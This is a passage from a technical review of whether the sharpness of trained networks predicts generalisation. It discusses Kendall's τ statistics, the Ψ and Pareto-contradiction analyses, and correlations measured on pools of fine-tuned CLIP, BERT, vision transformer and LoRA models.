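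If there are no ties, the share of agreeing pairs is (1 + τ)/2. A τ of 0.2 therefore means that the flatter model is better in only 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

Because τ uses only the order, it is the same whether we rank sharpness or its logarithm, and a model a thousand times sharper than the rest has no extra influence. The drawback is that a pair of models 0.1 points apart in test error counts as much as a pair 10 points apart. A pair with equal errors counts as neither agreeing nor disagreeing. A variant called τ-b corrects for such ties, which are common with small test sets.

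### How large a correlation chance can produce

If sharpness and test error are unrelated and the models are independent, τ averages zero and has a standard error of

√[2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1))]

for n models. Valz and McLeod, in *A tremendously simplified derivation of the variance of Kendall's τ*, give a short proof. Go through the models from flattest to sharpest, and for each one count the flatter models that have a higher error. With no association, the count for the k-th model is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to k − 1, whatever the earlier counts were, so its variance is (k² − 1)/12. These counts add up to the number of disagreeing pairs, D. Summing the variances gives n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72 for D, and the formula follows because τ = 1 − 4D/(n(n − 1)).

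| Models in the pool | Standard error of τ |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 35 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 0.10 |
| 72 | 0.08 |

As a rough rule, a τ within two standard errors of zero is compatible with no association. With 50 models, that range is −0.2 to 0.2. In the five-model example, 14 of the 120 possible orders of the test errors give a τ of 0.6 or more, so a τ that high would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

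The formula assumes a single, pre-planned comparison. Someone who tries five radii, two types of perturbation and two ways of treating the logits gets 20 values of τ, and on average one will fall outside two standard errors even if sharpness is unrelated to generalisation. It is safer to name one main measure in advance and treat the rest as exploration.

τ does not test the weak hypothesis, that the flattest models generalise well even if sharper ones sometimes do too. For that, one can look at the flattest few directly. If the five flattest of 50 models all have below-median test error, chance is an unlikely explanation, since five models picked at random would manage it only 2.5% of the time.

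### Models that share settings

The standard error above is too small for most real pools. Suppose a pool of 72 models consists of 12 combinations of settings with six seeds each. If sharpness and test error both depend mainly on the settings, the six models that share a combination give largely the same information, and the pool contains far fewer than 72 independent observations.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026), a paper on rating AI systems by human preference, gives the usual formula: correlated observations in groups of size m multiply the variance of a mean by 1 + (m − 1)r, where r is the correlation within a group. For the relation between two quantities, r is roughly the product of their separate within-group correlations. If these are 0.7 for both sharpness and test error, r is about 0.5 and the variance is 3.5 times as large. The 72 models then carry about as much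 information as 21 independent ones, and the standard error of τ is about 0.16 instead of 0.08. This is only an approximation for τ, but the problem is well known. *Significance testing of rank cross-correlations between autocorrelated time series with short-range dependence* describes the same inflation in time series.

A better check is to keep each group of six seeds together, shuffle the groups' test errors among the 12 settings many times, and count how often the shuffled τ is at least as large as the real one. Varying only the seed avoids the problem, but the result then applies only to differences between seeds.

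Shuffling groups gives a more realistic standard error, but it doesn't test whether sharpness itself affects generalisation. A setting such as the learning rate may change sharpness and test error separately, so the two can be correlated even if sharpness has no effect on test error.

### Varying one setting at a time

Jiang and colleagues designed their 2019 study to address this last problem. Their main pool had 2,187 convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, one for each combination of seven settings with three values each. The rest of the 10,000 networks were repeats or were trained on a second dataset, of house numbers.

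Besides τ over the whole pool, they computed a "granulated" version. For each of the seven settings, they computed τ over the three networks that differed only in that setting, then averaged it over all 729 combinations of the other six. The mean of the seven resulting scores is called Ψ. They illustrated the difference with a hypothetical measure that detects a network's depth perfectly and guesses at random between networks of equal depth. It would reach a τ of 0.36 in their pool but a Ψ of only 0.11.

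They also measured sharpness by finding the largest perturbation that keeps the training error at or below 10%, rather than fixing a radius and recording how much the loss rises. A sharp network tolerates only a small perturbation. The table gives the results for two worst-case measures, one of which scales the perturbation to the size of each weight.

| Setting varied | Unscaled | Scaled to weight size |
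|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| Dropout | −0.36 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.72 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.59 | 0.74 |
| Width | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Mean of the seven (Ψ) | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Whole pool (τ) | 0.40 | 0.48 |

The scaled sharpness measure did well, with a Ψ of 0.52. Ranking the networks by their true gap plus random noise of 2 percentage points would give a slightly lower Ψ of 0.49. Depth contributes the highest score, but it cannot vary among models fine-tuned from one checkpoint. Without depth and width, the mean for sharpness is still 0.50.

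Jiang and colleagues got a weaker result from a stricter test, which measured how much knowing which of two networks is sharper helps predict which has the larger generalisation gap, given up to two of their settings. In the least favourable case, knowing which was sharper removed about 5% of the remaining uncertainty. Knowing the true gap with 2 points of noise added would have removed 16%.

Distance from the starting weights, another possible explanation for Keskar's batch-size results, correlated with the generalisation gap in the wrong direction. Networks that had moved further tended to have smaller gaps (τ = −0.26), even among those trained without weight decay. These networks started from random weights, so the result may not hold for distance from a pre-trained checkpoint.

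### Failures that averages hide

A Ψ of 0.52 means that sharpness gets the direction wrong in about 24% of comparisons. These errors could be spread evenly across the kinds of change one might make, or sharpness could be right for about three-quarters of them and always wrong for the rest. Anyone using sharpness to choose a learning rate needs to know how often it is wrong when the learning rate changes.

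*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* therefore looks at each measure's worst case. Each comparison is between two groups of networks that differ in one setting, such as depth 3 against depth 4. Ten seeds per group give 100 pairs, and the sign-error is the share of pairs in which a measure wrongly predicts which network generalises better. Every measure had a sign-error of 100% in at least one comparison.

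Scoring a measure by its worst case is severe, since a measure that is right in 999 comparisons and always wrong in one gets the worst possible score. Breaking the results down by comparison is more useful. One flatness measure with noise scaled to weight size predicted the effect of increasing depth from 3 to 4 well, but failed completely from 4 to 5. Nearly all its failures on depth came from CIFAR-10, where the smaller networks overfitted badly. When only the learning rate changed, measures based on weight size did better than the others.

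The paper also removed comparisons in which the difference in generalisation was within the noise, which left only 328 of the 4,000 comparisons between widths (8.2%). Jiang and colleagues did not filter out such comparisons, so their low scores for width may partly reflect noise in measured generalisation.

On CIFAR-10, no measure predicted the effect of depth much better than a coin flip on average, though several had done very well in the earlier study. The two studies' pools of networks covered different ranges of settings, and most networks in the earlier pool used dropout, while none in the later one did. A correlation found in one pool may therefore not hold in another, even with similar networks and the same data.

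*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) suggests another check, which is to make a small change to training that barely affects test error and see whether the measure also barely changes. The largest failures it reports are for the path norm, which measures the size of a network's weights along all routes from input to output. Changing the optimiser or the learning rate shifted the path norm by several orders of magnitude. A PAC-Bayes measure related to sharpness was much steadier, but it gave nearly the same values for three image datasets of very different difficulty. A fine-tuning study could apply the same check by looking for models with nearly equal test error and very different sharpness.

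### Sharpness and complexity as a pair

Jiang and colleagues also tested two formulas that combine sharpness with weight size, as Neyshabur and colleagues had recommended. The formulas had Ψ scores of 0.36 and 0.40, and removing weight size changed the scores little. In June 2026, Cheng and colleagues asked whether the idea was wrong or whether combining two quantities into one number had lost information.

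They make a prediction only when both quantities agree. If one model has both lower sharpness and lower complexity than another, it should have the smaller generalisation gap. The Pareto contradiction rate is the share of these pairs in which it has the larger gap instead. For example:

| Model | Sharpness | Complexity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 4 |
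| D | 4 | 4 | 3 |

B is flatter than C but more complex, so the method makes no prediction for that pair. It predicts which model has the larger gap in each of the other five pairs. D should have a larger gap than B and C, but its gap is smaller than both. Two of the five predictions therefore fail, which is a failure rate of 40%.

Their 16 pairings combine four measures of sharpness with four of complexity. The sharpness measures are the trace and top eigenvalue of the Hessian, each at an infinitesimal radius and at a large one, and all four scale perturbations to weight size. At the large radius, the noise for the trace has a standard deviation of half each weight's size. The complexity measures are:

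- the parameter norm, or length of the weight vector;
- the function norm, which is the overall size of the logits on a fixed reference set, after subtracting each example's mean logit;
- the path norm;
- the product of the layers' spectral norms, where a spectral norm is the most a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input.

The study trained about 50 networks in each of 12 setups, varying the learning rate, batch size, weight decay and momentum. It kept only networks with a training loss of at most 0.01, which left between 24 and 58 per setup.

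### Evidence on the radius

The radius made the largest difference. One comparison used ResNet-18, a small image network, without batch normalisation (which standardises a layer's signals across the examples in a batch). The infinitesimal trace paired with the parameter norm had a contradiction rate of 49.5%, about the same as guessing. Using the trace at the large radius instead lowered the rate to 3.4%. In the same comparison for VGG13, another image network, the rate fell from 61.0% to 3.0%.

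These error rates are low partly because they leave out the difficult comparisons, the pairs of models on which the two measures disagree. Exactly one measure is wrong in each of those pairs, so the paper's results for each measure alone show how many pairs were left out. For ResNet-18, large-radius sharpness alone is wrong in 19.1% of pairs and the parameter norm alone in 36.4%, so the 3.4% error rate must cover only about 48% of all pairs. The lowest rate in the study, 1.2%, is one pair in which both measures are wrong, out of about 84 pairs on which they agree and 435 in total.

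The single-measure rates cover every pair, and τ equals 1 minus twice the rate. The table gives these rates for some of the pools, using the trace to measure sharpness, and includes one pairing for comparison. SGD is ordinary stochastic gradient descent, WideResNet is a wider relative of ResNet-18, and "no norm" means without the network's usual normalisation layers.

| Pool | Infinitesimal trace | Large-radius trace | Function norm | Large-radius trace and function norm |
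|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, SGD | 55.4% | 13.3% | 25.7% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18, no norm, SGD | 63.4% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 1.5% |
| ResNet-18, AdamW | 78.4% | 38.3% | 19.7% | 3.6% |
| WideResNet, SGD | 46.0% | 5.8% | 10.9% | 1.7% |
| WideResNet, no norm, SGD | 58.1% | 46.3% | 29.1% | 31.3% |
| Vision transformer, AdamW | 84.8% | 26.6% | 12.0% | 9.4% |
| Vision transformer, no norm, AdamW | 39.4% | 32.0% | 17.2% | 12.8% |

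Enlarging the radius lowered the rate in all seven pools. For ResNet-18 without normalisation, τ rose from −0.27 to 0.62. This is strong evidence that curvature at a single point can be the wrong thing to measure, at least for small image networks.

The function norm was the most reliable measure to combine with sharpness. Together with the large-radius trace, it gave a rate below 10% in ten of the 12 pools. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four types of network, the rate was 2.1% with the function norm, compared with 29.9% with the parameter norm.

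One reason may be that the function norm identifies very confident models, which can look flat because their logits are large. But Cheng and colleagues measured the gap in loss rather than error. With training losses this low, the gap is almost the same as the test loss. Overconfident mistakes raise the test loss, so the function norm may partly be predicting overconfidence. Repeating the analysis with test error would show how much of the result depends on overconfidence.

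### Vision transformers and an unexplained case

Sharpness predicted generalisation less well for the vision transformers, which are the closest of these networks to today's language models. At an infinitesimal radius, the flatter model had the larger generalisation gap in 84.8% of pairs, a τ of −0.70. At the large radius, the trace ranked most pairs correctly, with a τ of 0.47, but the top eigenvalue was still wrong in 55.3% of pairs. Unlike in most of the pools, the choice between trace and top eigenvalue also mattered a great deal.

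Complexity alone predicted better than any measure of sharpness, with contradiction rates of 12.0% for the function norm and 13.0% for the parameter norm. A linear fit on the function norm explained 80% of the variation in the generalisation gap, and adding the large-radius trace raised this only to 82%. Without layer normalisation, a larger radius could make predictions worse. It raised the contradiction rate of the trace paired with the parameter norm from 24.5% to 39.5%.

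The WideResNet without batch normalisation is the only setup that no pairing explains well. Large-radius sharpness alone reached a τ of 0.88 with normalisation but 0.07 without it. Without normalisation, even the best of the 16 pairings had a contradiction rate of 27.7%. Cheng and colleagues leave open whether better measurements would solve this or whether a third factor is involved.

### What carries over to fine-tuning

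Cheng and colleagues studied only image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 or the similar CIFAR-100, and their paper describes no pre-training or fine-tuning. Jiang and colleagues did not start from pre-trained models either. Their methods are easy to apply to fine-tuning, but their numerical results may not hold there.

The parameter norm would probably be much less useful. If the pre-trained weights have length 100 and each run moves them by 1, all the fine-tuned models have norms between 99 and 101. Distance from the checkpoint is a natural replacement, but Cheng and colleagues did not test it. The function norm still works in principle, but in a language model it might mostly measure the logits of irrelevant words, which is also the problem with logit normalisation.

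The best radius is also uncertain. Noise of half each weight's size is much larger than the changes fine-tuning makes, and it might damage every model in the pool so badly that their differences disappear. The results on small networks are still a good reason to include some large radii. If one radius stands out, the fair test is to keep that radius fixed and compute τ on a new pool.

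## Results on collections of fine-tuned models

Nearly all the published correlations between sharpness and generalisation for separately fine-tuned transformers come from two sets of models that other researchers trained for different purposes. Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned the image model CLIP many times to study the effect of averaging several models' weights. McCoy, Min and Linzen fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times to see how much the resulting models differed on unfamiliar sentences. Reusing these models saves a great deal of training, but results that appear separate can share quirks of the same models.

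As before, a positive τ favours flatter models and a negative τ favours sharper ones.

### CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet

CLIP is a model trained to match images with captions, and its weights are a popular starting point for image classifiers. The 72 models in the pool are the original and 71 copies fine-tuned on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. Wortsman and colleagues chose each copy's learning rate, number of epochs, weight decay, label smoothing and data augmentation at random.

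Andriushchenko and colleagues computed 12 versions of adaptive sharpness for every model: worst-case and average-case, with and without logit normalisation, at three radii each. They compared these with the error on ImageNet and on five other test sets. ImageNet-V2 has new photographs collected in the same way as the originals. The other four differ systematically from the training data. ImageNet-R has paintings, toys and other renditions, ImageNet-Sketch has drawings, ImageNet-A has photographs that fool classifiers, and ObjectNet has household objects in unusual positions. At the middle radius, the values of τ were:

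| Sharpness | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 0.20 | 0.08 | −0.51 | −0.18 | −0.58 | −0.51 |
| Worst-case, normalised logits | 0.04 | −0.10 | −0.39 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.47 |
| Average-case | 0.06 | 0.03 | −0.34 | −0.12 | −0.50 | −0.37 |
| Average-case, normalised logits | −0.21 | −0.32 | −0.02 | −0.27 | −0.06 | −0.21 |

On ordinary ImageNet photographs, sharpness had almost no predictive value. Across all 12 versions, τ ranged only from −0.21 to 0.20. Five values were more than two standard errors from zero, but three of those were positive and two were negative.

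On the shifted test sets, sharper models tended to have lower error, the opposite of what the theory predicts. Of the 48 values of τ for these four sets, 44 are negative. The strongest is −0.67, for average-case sharpness and ImageNet-A, where the sharper model had the lower error in about 83% of pairs. The 48 values aren't independent, since they all come from the same 72 models. The learning rate probably explains much of the pattern, because low rates left the models both sharper and closer to the original CLIP, which performs well on unfamiliar images.

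All four exceptions come from average-case sharpness at the largest radius. With normalised logits, τ for ImageNet-A was −0.33 at the smallest radius and 0.23 at the largest. Researchers who used only the largest radius could have reported that flatter models do better on ImageNet-A.

### BERT models that differ only in their seed

The BERT models learned to classify pairs of sentences from the MNLI dataset by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. The seed changed only the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the examples.

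A second dataset, HANS, tests whether a model relies on shortcuts. For example, "The judge was helped by the lawyer" doesn't imply "The judge helped the lawyer", but a model that checks only for shared words will predict that it does. The study uses three HANS subsets, each covering a different shortcut. In "lexical overlap", the second sentence reuses words from the first. In "subsequence", it is an unbroken run of words from the first, and in "constituent", it is a complete phrase from the first.

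Andriushchenko and colleagues drew 50 of the 100 models at random. The models' errors on lexical overlap ranged from 45% to 95%, so there was plenty for sharpness to explain. The table gives the range of τ, with and without logit normalisation:

| Sharpness | MNLI | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, all three radii | −0.11 to 0.05 | −0.24 to −0.09 | −0.22 to −0.12 | −0.21 to −0.07 |
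| Average-case, two smaller radii | −0.37 to −0.34 | −0.58 to −0.31 | −0.39 to −0.23 | 0.13 to 0.24 |
| Average-case, largest radius | 0.01 to 0.04 | −0.29 to −0.16 | −0.27 to −0.09 | 0.05 |

The paper's main text focuses on worst-case sharpness at the smallest radius, for which no τ exceeds 0.04, and concludes that sharpness can't usefully distinguish these models. That conclusion is fair for worst-case sharpness, where most τ values are within two standard errors of zero.

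For average-case sharpness, the τ of −0.58 on lexical overlap is almost six standard errors from zero, too far to be explained by trying many combinations. The sharper model had the lower error in 79% of pairs. Differences in confidence can't fully explain this, because τ still reached −0.48 with normalised logits. The learning rate can't explain it either, since it was the same for every model. Average-case sharpness is therefore related to how these models handle unfamiliar sentences, but on two of the three subsets the sharper models do better.

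### Vision transformers trained further on ImageNet

The same paper studies two pools of vision transformers trained by Steiner and colleagues. The first contains 56 models trained from scratch on ImageNet for 300 epochs, then for 20,000 more steps on the same images. The models differ in augmentation (seven levels), weight decay (two levels), whether dropout and a related technique were used, and the learning rate in the second stage (two values). Their test errors range from 21.8% to 37.2%.

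The second stage adds no new data, so it is not fine-tuning in the usual sense. The 56 models come from only 28 first-stage runs, so they probably carry less information than 56 independent models would.

The second pool is closer to ordinary fine-tuning. Its models used the same settings but trained first on ImageNet-21k, a much larger collection, and then on ImageNet. Two of them had errors close to 100%, and leaving those out gives a pool of 54. For test error on ImageNet, τ across the three radii was:

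| Sharpness | ImageNet only (56 models) | ImageNet-21k first (54 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | −0.42 to −0.34 | −0.13 to −0.10 |
| Worst-case, normalised logits | −0.11 to 0.09 | −0.49 to −0.45 |
| Average-case | −0.55 to 0.13 | −0.11 to −0.02 |
| Average-case, normalised logits | 0.42 to 0.46 | −0.25 to −0.11 |

In the first pool, average-case sharpness with normalised logits predicted generalisation quite well. It also had a positive τ on all five other test sets, between 0.29 and 0.44, and the flattest models by this measure had low error on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. This is the paper's best result for flatness among transformers. But in the second pool, τ for the same measure was negative at every radius, so anyone who relied on it because of the first pool's results would have done worse than chance.

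Worst-case sharpness with normalised logits can track a training setting instead of generalisation. In the first pool, it cleanly separated models trained with dropout from those trained without, but the two groups did not differ consistently in test error. Within each group, models with more weight decay did better on shifted images, but sharpness did not reflect this.

Comparing the two pools also doesn't support the claim that flatter models generalise better. The models pretrained on ImageNet-21k generalised much better, but their worst-case sharpness was considerably higher.

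### CLIP measured again with geodesic sharpness

da Silva and colleagues suspected that these weak results came from the measure. They measured the 72 CLIP models and 35 of the 100 BERT models again with geodesic sharpness, which corrects for the attention symmetries. Their outcome was the generalisation gap in error, where Andriushchenko and colleagues had mainly used test error.

| Sharpness | CLIP (72 models) | BERT (35 models) |
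|---|---|---|
| Worst-case adaptive | −0.41 | 0.06 |
| Geodesic, inv metric | −0.71 | 0.28 |
| Geodesic, mixed metric | −0.70 | 0.38 |

The CLIP result is the strongest τ for any pool of fine-tuned transformers in these studies. The sharper model had the smaller gap in about 85% of pairs, compared with 70% for adaptive sharpness. The gaps ranged from about 4 to 20 percentage points, so the ranking doesn't depend on tiny differences. The two metrics agree closely.

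The CLIP pool mixes short and long training runs and a range of learning rates, so its models very likely differ in how well they fit the training data. The ranking by sharpness may reflect those differences in fit. It would help to know whether sharpness predicts the generalisation gap any better than training error alone, and how geodesic sharpness correlates with test error, which is what someone choosing a model usually cares about.

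The −0.41 for adaptive sharpness is also puzzling, because Andriushchenko and colleagues found correlations between −0.08 and 0.20 for worst-case adaptive sharpness and ImageNet test error on the same 72 models. The change of outcome seems unlikely to explain this, since their results differed little when they used the generalisation gap instead. The two papers also define the allowed perturbations differently, one with a box around the weights and the other with a ball, and this may matter more than one would expect. Some of the apparent advantage of geodesic sharpness over the 2023 results could therefore come from choices unrelated to attention symmetries. The fair comparison is between −0.41 and −0.71, since da Silva and colleagues measured both.

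### BERT measured again with geodesic sharpness

For BERT, the correlation has the opposite sign, so flatter models have smaller gaps. The correlations are also weaker, with τ at 0.28 and 0.38, meaning that the flatter model had the smaller gap in 64% and 69% of pairs. The paper's abstract describes the correlation as strong for both text and images, which overstates the BERT results.

With 35 models, these values are 2.4 and 3.2 standard errors from zero. That would be fairly convincing, but the result depends to some extent on further choices. Four settings of the small constant that stabilises the inv metric gave a τ of 0.21, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.28. The headline figure is the highest of these, and the lowest is within two standard errors of zero.

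A bigger concern is that the gaps span only about half a percentage point, from about 10.2 to 10.8. The MNLI test set has just under 10,000 examples. If exactly one of two models is right on 600 of them, the difference between their test errors has a standard error of about 0.25 points, nearly half the range of the pool. Many of these models would probably rank differently on a new set of test sentences. Noise of this kind usually weakens a correlation, so the true correlation might be stronger than 0.38. But even a perfect ranking would be of little practical use when the best and worst models are about half a point apart.

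When da Silva and colleagues removed the new measure of length from the method, τ fell to −0.15 for the inv metric and 0.01 for the mixed one. When they removed the curved path instead, it fell only to 0.22 and 0.24. This is reasonable evidence that respecting the attention symmetries matters on BERT, but much weaker evidence that the curved path does.

They say they cannot explain why the sign differs between CLIP and BERT, and write that until someone understands it, "this limits its utility as a predictive tool". This limit is serious because, given a new task and a pool of fine-tuned models, nobody could say in advance whether to pick the sharpest or the flattest. Learning the sign would require measuring the gap for some of the models, and by then it would be easier to measure it for all of them.

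The BERT results also conflict with each other if read as statements about flatness in general. Average-case adaptive sharpness has a τ of about −0.35 with MNLI test error at the smaller radii, while geodesic sharpness has a τ of about 0.3 with the generalisation gap on the same task. Both results may well be right, because they use different measures of sharpness and different outcomes. Whether flatter BERT models generalise better therefore depends on how flatness and generalisation are defined.

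### Sharpness between the original and fine-tuned CLIP

Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet usually makes it better on ImageNet and worse on shifted images. Robust fine-tuning tries to keep the best of both by blending the two sets of weights:

w(α) = αw₀ + (1 − α)w₁,

where w₀ is the original ("zero-shot") model and w₁ is the fine-tuned one. Often, some blend is more accurate on shifted images than the original model. Sometimes none is, and it would be useful to know which case to expect.

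*In Search of the Successful Interpolation* (Abdollahpoorrostam, 2024) tested whether sharpness predicts which interpolated models succeed. It measured average-case adaptive sharpness along each interpolation path for nine CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet, with ImageNet-A as the shifted test set. Overall sharpness did not identify the successful interpolations. The paper gives no correlation coefficient but reports that flatter solutions consistently did worse on shifted data, in line with the results from the larger CLIP pool.

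This agreement is weaker support than it seems. The study measured sharpness on ImageNet-A rather than on training images, and used a radius of 1, so the noise in each weight was as large as the weight. Noise that strong probably ruins every model. Suppose it raises the loss to 7 for all of them. A good model with a loss of 2 then gets a sharpness of 5, and a bad model with a loss of 4 gets a sharpness of 3. The bad model looks flatter only because its loss started higher.

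The study's positive finding concerns single layers. Abdollahpoorrostam first looked for "straggler" layers by starting from the original model and blending in one layer of the fine-tuned model at a time. A layer is a straggler if the loss on ImageNet-A rises above the average of the losses at the two ends during blending. Abdollahpoorrostam then perturbed one layer at a time along the ordinary path and measured the sharpness of that layer alone.

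In models that no blend improved, at least one layer had almost zero sharpness. In models where blending worked well, such a layer appeared at the blend with the highest accuracy, just before accuracy began to fall. The warning sign is therefore an unusually flat layer rather than an unusually sharp one, but because it appears in both kinds of model, only its position along the blending path distinguishes them.

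The layer-by-layer analysis covers only four models, two of each kind, which is enough to suggest a hypothesis but not to test it. The researchers also set a random half of the weights in the layers with near-zero sharpness to zero before blending. This prevented the collapse in accuracy in two models that had failed before, which is consistent with these layers causing the collapse. Repeating the test on layers of ordinary sharpness would show whether the choice of layer matters or whether weakening any part of the fine-tuned model would help.

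### Transfer from English to other languages

*Generalization Measures for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2024) reports some of the highest correlations between flatness and good generalisation. Bassi, Ataman and Cho fine-tuned multilingual language models on English examples only and tested them in other languages. Their main task was XNLI, a translation of the MNLI task into 14 languages. To measure sharpness, they added a little noise to the weights, took a step up the gradient, limited the total change to a small fraction of the weights' norm and recorded the rise in loss.

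For mBERT, a multilingual version of BERT, the correlation between sharpness and accuracy was −0.85 with ordinary training and between −0.58 and −0.79 with three other training methods, including SAM. For mT5-small, another multilingual model, it was −0.41. These figures use accuracy instead of error, so negative values mean that flatter models tended to be more accurate. They are linear correlations rather than values of τ, so their sizes aren't directly comparable with the CLIP and BERT results.

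The main difficulty is that each point in these correlations is a language rather than a model. The weights are the same for every language, so sharpness differs only because the examples do. The result shows that a model's loss is steeper in languages it handles badly, which is expected because wrong answers produce larger gradients than confident right ones, so a step up the gradient raises the loss more. It doesn't show that the flatter of two models transfers better. It also has little practical value, because anyone with the labelled examples needed to compute the loss in a language can measure accuracy directly.

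These correlations also rest on few data points, because each language supplies only one. On a second task, recognising paraphrases in seven languages, three models had correlations of −0.29, −0.62 and −0.71. With seven points, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level, and none of the three does. On XNLI the threshold is a little over 0.5. The four mBERT correlations exceed it, but the one for mT5 does not. Related languages such as French and Spanish are not fully independent, so the effective number of points is even smaller.

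The results here also depended on the choice of measure. When Bassi and colleagues used a formula adapted from Jiang and colleagues, the correlations for the four mBERT versions ranged from −0.47 to 0.25. They attribute this to the search for the radius, which tended to stop at one extreme or the other. They chose the noise level in their own measure separately for each model, which makes comparisons between models less reliable.

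Their experiments allow one comparison between models, though with only four training methods it proves little. SAM and a penalty on the Fisher information, a quantity related to curvature, both produced flatter mBERT models than ordinary training, and these were the two flattest of the four. SAM had the best average accuracy across languages, but the model trained with the Fisher penalty generally did worse than the others.

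Pooling models trained with different methods can also create a correlation between flatness and generalisation. *From Sharpness to Better Generalization for Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025) compares synthetic-speech detectors and finds that flatter ones tend to have lower error on unseen test sets, though the strength of the relationship varies between sets. Some of the models were trained with SAM and others with Adam, and the SAM models were generally flatter and more accurate. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect the training method. Computing the correlation separately within each group would show whether it does.

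### Decoder language models and LoRA adapters

BERT is a much smaller model than today's chat models and was built to classify and label text, whereas chat models are decoders, which generate text one token at a time. The largest body of evidence on fine-tuned decoders comes from *TuneAhead*, which covers more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model with 7 billion weights. The flatness signal came from the first 100 training steps, and the outcome was final accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects.

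Flatness and the steadiness of the loss during those 100 steps were the two signals that most influenced the system's forecasts. Successful runs had flatness scores clustered around 0.6, and scores below 0.5 went with poor results. The paper gives no separate correlation between flatness and final accuracy, but the rank correlation was roughly 0.2 or more in size, because the selection procedure discarded any signal below that.

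This is encouraging for flatness as an early warning, but it doesn't test whether flatter models generalise better in the usual sense. The runs used different datasets, so each had its own loss landscape. Many of the bad runs had obvious faults, such as many duplicate examples, and flatness may partly reflect these. The influence score measures how much the forecasting model used a signal, not how much worse its forecasts would be without that signal.

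The forecast errors suggest that other signals could provide much of the same predictive information as flatness. On 370 held-out runs, a forecast from the slope of the early loss curve alone had a typical error of 3.33 percentage points, compared with 3.38 for a forecast from all ten trial-run signals, including flatness. Adding 14 facts about the dataset reduced the error to 1.47. The best way to use these runs to test whether flatness predicts generalisation would be to group them by dataset and compute τ between flatness and final accuracy within each group.

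For LoRA more generally, Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) write in *EFlat-LoRA* that reducing sharpness is "highly correlated" with better generalisation. Their evidence is that a flatness-seeking version of LoRA usually scores higher than plain LoRA. This compares training methods, so it provides little evidence about whether sharpness can rank finished adapters. *5% > 100%* (2026) still described attention to flat minima in this kind of fine-tuning as "in its infancy".

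As of late 2026, no one appears to have published a τ between sharpness and generalisation across a pool of decoder language models fine-tuned on the same data, with or without LoRA. The evidence for language models still comes mainly from copies of BERT, a 2018 model with about 110 million weights. Most of the evidence for image models comes from the 72 CLIP models, and the vision transformers are a useful addition. These correlations may not hold for models many times larger.

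The table below uses τ except where marked, and reverses the signs of the cross-lingual results so that a positive number always favours flatness.

| Pool | Size | Sharpness measure | Outcome | Correlation | Which do better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 72 | Adaptive, worst-case | ImageNet test error | −0.08 to 0.20 | Neither, clearly |
| CLIP | 72 | Adaptive, worst-case | Error on four shifted sets | −0.58 to −0.06 | Sharper |
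| CLIP | 72 | Adaptive, average-case | Error on four shifted sets | −0.67 to 0.26 | Mostly sharper |
| CLIP | 72 | Adaptive, worst-case | Generalisation gap | −0.41 | Sharper |
| CLIP | 72 | Geodesic | Generalisation gap | −0.71 and −0.70 | Sharper |
| CLIP blends | 9 fine-tuned models | Adaptive, average-case, on ImageNet-A | ImageNet-A accuracy | Not given | Sharper |
| BERT | 50 | Adaptive, worst-case | MNLI test error | −0.11 to 0.05 | Neither |
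| BERT | 50 | Adaptive, average-case | HANS lexical overlap error | −0.58 to −0.16 | Sharper |
| BERT | 35 | Adaptive, worst-case | Generalisation gap | 0.06 | Neither |
| BERT | 35 | Geodesic | Generalisation gap | 0.28 and 0.38 | Flatter |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet only | 56 | Adaptive, all versions | ImageNet test error | −0.55 to 0.46 | Depends on the version |
| Vision transformers, ImageNet-21k first | 54 | Adaptive, all versions | ImageNet test error | −0.49 to −0.02 | Sharper |
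| mBERT and mT5 on XNLI | 5 models, compared across languages | Rise in loss after a gradient step | Accuracy by language | 0.41 to 0.85 (linear) | Flatter languages |
| Qwen2.5-7B with LoRA | Over 1,300 runs | Average-case, after 100 steps | MMLU accuracy | At least 0.2 (Spearman) | Flatter |

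## Why the correlation changes: learning rate, starting checkpoint and data

Training settings and the starting checkpoint can each affect both sharpness and test error. This can create a correlation between the two or change its sign, so the correlation may differ between model pools. Which measure of sharpness is informative also depends partly on the data.

### The learning rate limits sharpness

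Gradient descent with learning rate η can't settle where the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian is above 2/η, a limit known as the edge of stability. The limit is 200 for η = 0.01 and 20 for η = 0.1. If two runs end near their limits, the difference between their largest eigenvalues mostly reflects their learning rates.

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2022), in *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, tested whether this flattening is what makes large learning rates useful. They trained VGG-11, an image network, on CIFAR-10 without batch normalisation until it reached 99% training accuracy. Larger learning rates (η) gave a smaller top eigenvalue with batches of 100 and with batches of 5,000. Test accuracy also rose with the small batches, but with the large ones it levelled off even though the eigenvalue kept falling and stayed close to 2/η. Between these two batch sizes, the benefit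 of a large learning rate faded gradually as the batches grew.

Some runs with large and small batches reached similar eigenvalues, and the small-batch ones were much more accurate. This is evidence against the idea that flatness helps only when the eigenvalue is below a level that the large-batch runs never reached.

Kaur and colleagues also raised the batch size and learning rate together, keeping their ratio fixed. Test accuracy stayed about the same while the eigenvalue fell. Other changes to training separated the two as well:

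- SAM lowered the eigenvalue at both batch sizes but improved accuracy only with small batches.
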